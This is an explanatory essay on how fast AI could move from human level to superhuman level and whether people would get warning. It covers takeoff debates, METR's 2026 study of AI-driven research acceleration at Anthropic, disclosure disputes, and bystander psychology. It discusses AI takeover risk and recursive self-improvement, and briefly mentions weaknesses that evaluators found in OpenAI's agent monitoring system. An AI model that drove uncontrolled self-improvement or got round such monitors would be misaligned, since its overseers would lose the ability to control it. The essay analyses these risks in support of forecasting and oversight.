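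Many of the jumps also mattered little. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Germans built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. Penicillin, though, caused no jump in the trends that AI Impacts checked. Jumps were most common in features that were not the main point of a technology, such as a ship's size. This is some reason to expect fewer jumps in AI's overall ability, which companies are working hard to improve, although Grace lists the effect of such effort as an open question.

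Neither of the two AI trends in the study, image recognition and chess, had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. But a smooth trend doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In the late 1950s, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and they were about 30 years too early.

Grace noticed that the speed of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She suggests that someone who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards. This was a quick observation, but if it is right, people who dismiss a sudden advance in AI as a one-off would often be wrong.

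### Two views of AI's last steps

A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of world output, meaning everything the world produces in a year. He expects output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Even this "slow" version would be far faster than recent growth. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take average growth of 19% a year.

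One simple curve with this pattern is

W(t) = C / (T − t),

where *W* is world output, *C* is a constant and *T* is the year in which the curve would become infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A four-year doubling begins eight years before *T* and ends four years before it, and the first one-year doubling begins two years after that. But growth would already have reached 5% a year twelve years before the four-year doubling began. If the economy followed such a curve, governments would have many years in which to notice.

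Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that can do something extraordinary, somebody will probably build one that does it slightly worse. If the better AI would be worth trillions of dollars, the slightly worse one would be very valuable too, and companies would compete to sell it. For progress to jump, all of them would have to overlook an easy improvement until one company found it. That is plausible in a small field that few people care about, but less so in one that attracts enormous investment.

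Yudkowsky replies that gradual improvement can have sudden effects, and one of his examples is a nuclear reactor. Suppose each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones. If *k* is below 1, a single neutron eventually produces a chain of

1 / (1 − k)

neutrons in all, including itself. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 the sum has no limit. AI that improves AI might behave similarly, with each improvement leading to less than one further improvement until some small advance tips it over the threshold.

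He also points to human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same design, but only humans built an industrial civilisation. Nobody looking at our ancestors' tools a million years ago would have guessed that humans would walk on the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability, whereas AI companies are trying to produce useful AI, so they should find and sell the intermediate versions that natural selection didn't favour.

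The reactor example also has a weakness. As Fermi's team built the first reactor layer by layer, they measured the neutrons and calculated in advance which layer would make the reaction sustain itself, so the threshold did not surprise them. A threshold in AI research might likewise surprise only people without access to the measurements.

Yudkowsky's point about outward signs seems stronger than his point about thresholds. An AI could become very good at research inside one company while regulations and old habits kept it out of hospitals and building sites. World output would then hardly change before the AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano can reply that many industries have few such barriers, and that AI companies' revenue should show what is coming.

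So far, each of them has been right about something. METR's time horizon has risen fairly steadily for years, and AI companies' revenue has soared, but growth in world output has not sped up noticeably. If world output were to double during 2030, Christiano's sequence would hold only if it had also doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. After 3% growth in 2026, that would take about 25% growth in each of the next three years. Someone who expects AI to transform the whole economy by 2030 therefore has to expect either growth that fast to begin almost at once or a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

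In 2021 the two men also forecast whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This slightly favours Yudkowsky, whose forecast made the result at least twice as likely as Christiano's did, but both thought it would probably not happen.

### How timing affects suddenness

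If human-level AI arrives early, people will have less time to prepare, but the takeoff could also be slower. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made this argument in February 2023, writing that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. One reason was that an early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning a stock of computing power that AI developers could suddenly put to use.

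Suppose a better algorithm is the only thing still needed for human-level AI, and the world's stock of suitable chips doubles every year. If someone finds the algorithm five years later, there will be 32 times as many chips to run it on, so the first human-level AI could have 32 times as many copies at work, including on AI research. If computing power is what's missing, there is no overhang of unused chips, because developers would build human-level AI as soon as they could afford enough chips, with few to spare.

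Altman also thought AI developers could coordinate more easily if timelines were short, because fewer companies and governments would have joined the race. He thought a slow takeoff would let people study increasingly capable systems before the most dangerous ones appeared.

Critics of the argument for building AI quickly, before there are too many chips, objected that racing ahead creates demand for chips. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, companies spent vastly more on chips, which enlarged the stock. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production, a goal that is hard to reconcile with that argument.

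A second objection is that the years before human-level AI are valuable because researchers can use them to make AI safer. Suppose human-level AI is four years away at the normal pace. Developers pause for three years, and the computing power that builds up during the pause lets them reach human-level AI in two more years. It arrives after five years instead of four, but society has only two years of active progress, instead of four, in which to study systems that are close to human level.

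Whether that is a good trade depends on how much people can usefully do in advance. The two lost years could matter more than the extra one if safety researchers need to experiment on nearly human-level systems, but the extra year could matter more if governments mostly need time to pass laws and sign treaties. Altman's argument is therefore reasonable in principle, but it works only if developers avoid creating an overhang themselves.

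Long timelines don't always lead to a sudden takeoff. Human-level AI could arrive late because progress depends on slow things such as building power stations and running physical experiments, which would also slow the takeoff. The most dangerous delay would be if a single missing idea held AI back while the stock of chips built for other uses kept growing.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

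In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers considered an argument for an "intelligence explosion": if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Two other questions asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrived:

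| Development | Median chance within 2 years of HLMI | Median chance within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The medians were the same in the 2016 survey, except that the last figure was 50%. Between 2016 and 2023, then, researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but their expectations of what would follow it hardly changed.

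The second row implies a chance of about 5% a year in the first two years and about 3% a year after that. These are medians of separate answers, but they suggest that researchers think a takeoff could begin quickly but don't expect it to. They provide little information about warning before HLMI, because the questions covered only the period after its arrival.

Davidson expected more of the change to happen in a shorter period. *The AI explosion might never happen* gives his median estimate as 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years, for the step from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The 20% mark might serve as a warning, if people could tell when AI had reached it.

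In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on faster AI progress with eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that, at some point before 2029, effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

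METR then asked how those answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. By Bayes' rule, that increase implies the superforecasters thought this result was about two and a half times as likely if rapid acceleration was coming as if it wasn't. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, would have given both groups little new evidence, because many of them already expected AI to achieve such scores by 2027.

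The two groups disagreed far more about the effects. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Many experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

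The survey had only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have come out differently. The survey is more useful for showing where the two groups disagree. Once AI could manage month-long projects, they might give a government similar answers about whether AI research was about to speed up, but they would still give opposite advice about whether to prepare for a catastrophe.

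### Whether AI research could run away

Naam (2026) argues against an explosion in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published that September. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If the loop behaves like the simple reactor, this puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2. AI would then speed up its own development, but each improvement would lead to only 11% to 25% more improvement in total.

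Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Research also has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the last. Keeping up the pace therefore takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

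The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each further unit of progress took more resources than the last. In their model, new ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. Someone can therefore accept that AI progress has sped up recently and still doubt that the loop will make it run out of control.

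That matters because Naam's fourth reason is weaker now than when he wrote. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that progress had sped up at Anthropic and guessed that most of the acceleration there was due to AI. This makes an estimate based on the absence of acceleration look too low, though it doesn't show that *k* is close to 1. Naam himself calls for better data and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

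Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the other direction. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He writes that AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by autumn 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because in both, AI can check its results, practise thousands of times and combine ideas from neighbouring fields.

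The comparison is weakest where checking an idea takes a lot of computing power. Verifying a proof by computer takes little, but finding out whether a new training method works on the largest models may require training one. AI could still make rapid progress by testing ideas on small models, as human researchers do. How far it got would depend on how often those results carried over to large models.

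The loop may also have a maximum speed. For AI's abilities to become infinite at a definite date, even in theory, the time each generation of AI takes to produce the next would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves this and shows that growth can be faster than exponential without such a date. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would fit into 30 months. But if training and testing always took at least a month, the loop would reach that limit after about eight generations and then produce one new generation a month.

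That would still be extremely fast for parliaments, so such a limit could rule out infinite growth without giving governments much more time. They would have more time if Naam is right, because progress would still depend heavily on human researchers, new chips and money. But he still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and Smith expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

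## What insiders and outside evaluators knew in 2026

In 2026, AI companies held the best evidence about how much AI was speeding up its own development. Outsiders could test released models and read the figures companies chose to publish. They learned more on 5 November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the staff who worked on it thought that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Within days, several prominent forecasters had changed the dates in their forecasts.

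### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

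METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try those models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more access than it had expected.

METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. It removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

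Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making AI more capable and making it safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### Where "twice as fast" comes from

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

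That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

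The team's overall judgement also drew on the redacted evidence. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3, and its members did not all agree. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, so it could be right even if AI was improving more slowly at messier work.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, notes that METR was much less sure of this figure than of the acceleration itself. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training computation faster than before, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas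 with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

AI was still mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had been publishing signs of a speed-up for months. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's average engineer was shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure counts the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged, a share that passed 90% in September.

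Anthropic also tried to measure research as a whole. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Saying that Claude led the work is a much stronger claim than saying it wrote the code, so the 26% figure is probably closer to what forecasters want to know than the 90% figure, but it is also harder to check.

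In July a calculation from METR (2026) used the code figures to estimate how much faster researchers were working. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, and their output of code has risen by a factor *M*, a simple economic model puts their overall speed-up at

M^β.

With *β* = 50% and *M* = 8, the speed-up is 2.8. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It would fall further if AI wrote longer programs to do the same job. For example, if half of the new code were padding, the real increase would be only fourfold and the speed-up would be 2.

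Staff gave much higher figures when asked directly. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the October average was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

For overall AI progress to double in speed, researchers would have to be working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that before the acceleration, better software and more training computation each contributed one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units while computation still contributes one, software must contribute three. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.

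Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If that matters as much as labour does, labour has to increase four to nine times, which is the square of the speed-up in software. Improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates that labour has to increase roughly ten times, close to what the staff had said.

### New dates within a week

The day after METR's study appeared, Cotra argued in a post that a simple extrapolation, in which faster research produces better AI and better AI speeds up research further, would lead to superintelligence within a year.

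On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's two estimates together implied AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Eighty per cent of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance by November. The speedup also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

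They tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

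The last method gives the earliest date because it allows for AI speeding up research further. When the forecasters also required each run to have a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later again, since fewer of the remaining runs grew so rapidly. They settled on 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher and a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data about one company, much of it from the company itself. If Anthropic's speed-up was really 1.3, most of these dates would be too early.

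Paul Christiano, the researcher who had argued for a gradual takeoff, was even more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). In a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, according to Mowshowitz, he thought a takeover was possible within six to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. That warning concerns the early end of his distribution and is little guide to his median estimate. Patel had also moved his date forward, to 2030 or earlier.

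Mowshowitz thought these people were moving in the right direction but should have moved months earlier. He also worried that some now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility, and he advised against any plan that would fail if it arrived later.

### Tadepalli changes his mind

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but by 22 November he was less comfortable with it. He doubted that superhuman AI research would quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything, and he now also doubted that AI had caused most of Anthropic's acceleration.

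METR had ruled out a faster increase in the computation used for training, but not in the computation used for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research built a model in which overall progress is 1.24 times as fast if computing power for experiments grows at twice its usual rate, even with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did increase its computing power for experiments, because a company whose researchers are getting more done has good reason to let them run more experiments.

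That argument partly supports the other side. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause of the speed-up. But a feedback loop that needs more chips at every turn can only go as fast as the company can get them, so the distinction matters for 2027 even if it matters little for deciding what caused the speed-up in 2026.

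Tadepalli also went back to the 12-fold speed-up that staff had reported. In his explainer he had put a more cautious sevenfold figure into Greenblatt's model, which was enough to speed up overall progress by about 1.6 times. He then worked out that, if the sevenfold figure were right, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. He suspected that the researchers themselves would disagree. The 98% figure fits a rule in which making everyone *s* times faster is worth as much as having *s*² times as many people, so at seven times the speed, one researcher is worth 49.

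OpenAI had asked its researchers almost the same question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, a team willing to shrink to 60% of its size to use the newer AI works about 1.3 times as fast with it, since 1/0.6 is 1.67 and the square root of that is 1.29. Greenblatt's model then gives an overall speed-up from AI labour of only 1.10 to 1.12 times.

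This is a better question than "how much faster are you?" because people have to imagine giving something up. But OpenAI's researchers may get less help than Anthropic's, and the comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out any help GPT-5.2 was already giving. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

If Tadepalli's two effects multiply, they come to just under 1.4, which is well below METR's central estimate but within its range and about the same as the figure METR got when it included other developers' models. He has therefore made it quite plausible that the acceleration was smaller and that AI caused a smaller share of it, but he has not shown that there was no acceleration.

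His remaining evidence is that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks in the autumn, after many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting the company as a leading developer. If better internal AI were now the main reason companies led, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. He acknowledges that DeepMind may still trail in its internal AI, which outsiders can't see.

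### What public models leave out

The case for a lasting acceleration depends a good deal on models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The company's technical reports had suggested that one exceptional model, Mythos Preview, caused a single jump. If so, progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have believed this had happened. Including the unreleased models makes it much harder to believe, because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

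dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways, including one with public models only. The writer, who suspected that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly, still found that a jump alone did not fit. A jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. Epoch AI had a similar problem with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best fit had both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep, but other curves did nearly as well on individual measures. A handful of public releases can't reliably tell a jump from a change of pace.

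Release dates are also a poor guide to when a model starts to matter. Brinsa considers the day when most employees could use a model one of the most useful dates in METR's study, since a model can help build its successor without ever going on sale. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The disclosure described the situation on 15 July, a month earlier.

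A delay of this kind leaves the public further behind as progress speeds up. Suppose staff get each model three months before everyone else. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the staff's best model has a horizon 1.8 times as long as the public's. If they double every 1.8 months, the staff's best model has a horizon about 3.2 times as long.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The public version of the August report also said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would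 have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic had made some of its doubts public. Benzinga (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was less confident in its claim than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. In Cotra's summary, the company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November the company warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had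 already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out nearly three months after the August report.

METR had criticized Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it. METR still accepted the conclusion, mostly because of evidence that emerged after the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report, too, relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

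Even Cotra, who works at METR, had not read the unredacted November study. The redactions included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so a specialist at the same organization had to trust the team's conclusion without seeing the reasons for it.

### Ninety-one per cent and thirty-nine

Anthropic surveyed its staff and the American public in August 2026 and published the results in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

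So ignorance of current AI does not explain the gap well. The gap may exist because staff had seen unreleased models that the public had not. It may also exist because staff watch AI improve month by month and expect this to continue, while most people picture 2030 with roughly today's AI.

A third possible explanation is that people who expect little from AI don't apply to work at Anthropic. The odds that a staff member expected such a discovery were about 10 to 1, compared with 0.64 to 1 for the public. If people who expect one were 16 times as likely as others to end up working there, self-selection would explain the whole gap. That ratio is large but possible for a company whose founders have talked about transformative AI since the beginning. Anthropic could learn more by asking new recruits the same question in their first week and again a year later. If more of them expected such a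 discovery the second time, that would suggest they had learned something inside the company.

The staff's view gained support in November, three months after the survey, when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Many people would consider the proof comparable to Nobel Prize-winning work, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

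### How much to trust the people who know most

In 2026, Anthropic's staff knew that AI was speeding up progress more than good outside forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR's study came out. Mowshowitz complains that insiders had been saying for months that progress was very fast, and that people believed them only when METR agreed.

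There were good reasons to wait for METR. Anthropic staff had reported that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and later that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd was sceptical because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the claim to mean that AI helped as much as if everyone could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and judged that very unlikely. Shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6.

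Anthropic also had money at stake, since investors might pay more for a company whose product seems to be building its successor. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the company's figures on AI-written code were unaudited and came out days after it filed to go public.

But a company that has published a threshold for dangerous acceleration also has some reason to report a number just below it, and in August Anthropic's public wording was more cautious than its private wording. In September its head, Dario Amodei, named AI building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down, though a cynic could call this advertising too. We can't tell from commercial incentives alone whether to adjust the company's figures up or down.

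Insiders' reports of what they have seen, such as a model's score or the date it came into use, deserve more weight than their impressions of how much faster they work. Their forecasts deserve even less weight, because company leaders have tended to predict dates that were somewhat too early. METR's study was valuable mainly because it let people without Anthropic shares examine the kind of evidence that insiders had seen directly.

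### The dispute over talking to METR

Evaluators who interview staff depend on what those staff feel free to tell them, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely staff can speak. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

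The three reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which is right. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint about confidential material, since an evaluator's visit doesn't entitle staff to share everything. But colleagues who don't know what was off limits will probably say less than they're allowed to. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. If staff tell evaluators only what they're sure they may say, evaluators could miss doubts that never reach an official document.

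### What disclosure would and wouldn't fix

METR was able to study Anthropic because Anthropic agreed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Legal duties would make warning depend less on goodwill and could cover companies that would never volunteer. Some rules for frontier developers exist or are on the way, and METR has summarised for laboratory staff the main provisions of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice.

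Judging by the autumn's arguments, the most useful disclosures would be the date on which most employees get a new model, the model's scores on a common set of tests, and the growth in computing power for experiments. The date and scores would show outsiders whether progress inside was speeding up, without telling rivals how to build the model. The growth in computing power would help to settle Tadepalli's main objection, but companies would be more reluctant to disclose it because it reveals something about their strategy.

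Publishing everything has a drawback if Anthropic is right that the details would help other developers go faster. Companies could instead report the sensitive parts to a government in confidence. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full study. Voters would still have only the redacted version, however, and a legislator who wanted to act on the redacted parts could not fully explain why.

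Full disclosure would not settle what the evidence means. METR said much of what Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to put it together. People who had spent eleven weeks with the data still disagreed. More readers might find mistakes that the team had missed, but they would not all reach the same estimate.

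Companies also can't disclose measurements they don't have. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks were close to the maximum by the autumn, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure, even in publicly available models. A rule requiring companies to publish test scores would provide little warning once every new model gets nearly full marks.

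The findings from a single visit also go out of date. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the version of the company's AI agent monitoring system in place up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, an annual inspector would have to catch up on as much progress at each visit as used to take two years.

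## Whether people recognise and act on warning signs

Better information from inside AI companies helps only if somebody acts on it. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued against counting on that. He expected every sign of human-level AI to remain open to dispute until the AI existed, so people who treated it as near before then would always have to worry about looking foolish.

### An alarm that never rings

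Yudkowsky compared AI to a fire. Smoke from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and leave when the alarm rings. He attributes this to the common knowledge an alarm creates. Everyone hears it, knows that everyone else has heard it, and so on, so nobody loses face by walking out.

Yudkowsky thought AI would never produce such an alarm. He based this partly on history, including the stories about Wilbur Wright and Fermi, and partly on the signs that leading AI researchers had said would convince them AGI was near: seeing how to build it with their existing tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, and being impressed by a machine's conversation. He argued that the first and third would come only at the end, and that the second might never come, because companies pay researchers to work on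 whatever is still hard.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within months a new paper reported about 70%. That didn't prove the forecast wrong, but he thought people who could say so little about the next two years had no basis for confidence about the next thirty.

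He offered a test for anyone who wants to wait for more certainty. They should imagine that everyone gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on what to do in that case. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about the date isn't what is stopping them.

We can already check the psychological claims behind Yudkowsky's main prediction, but we can't check the prediction itself until AGI arrives, because a convincing warning sign could still appear before then.

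### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. They varied who else was there:

| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students, none of whom knew about the experiment | 38% (three groups out of eight) |
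| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If three students each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was far lower, so the students must have influenced one another.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and they all mistake each other's calm for a sign that nothing is wrong. The online psychology textbook of CNM, a community college in New Mexico, gives another explanation, which is that company distracts people from their surroundings and they unconsciously count on others to take care of things. A public signal should help with pluralistic ignorance, but overcoming distraction and reliance on others may require giving somebody the job of responding.

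Later research found that the bystander effect depends on how serious the danger looks. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with company did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

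Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, reviewed the research on dangerous and non-dangerous emergencies, and others have summarised their results differently. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* describes the bystander effect as weaker when people perceive danger. Levine, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, write that the effect doesn't hold in dangerous emergencies, and that the presence of others can make people more likely to step in. They also cite a study of security-camera footage from three countries, which found that somebody intervened in nine out of ten violent incidents. That doesn't mean each bystander is likely to act, because if ten people are watching and each has a 20% chance of stepping in, somebody will do so 89% of the time.

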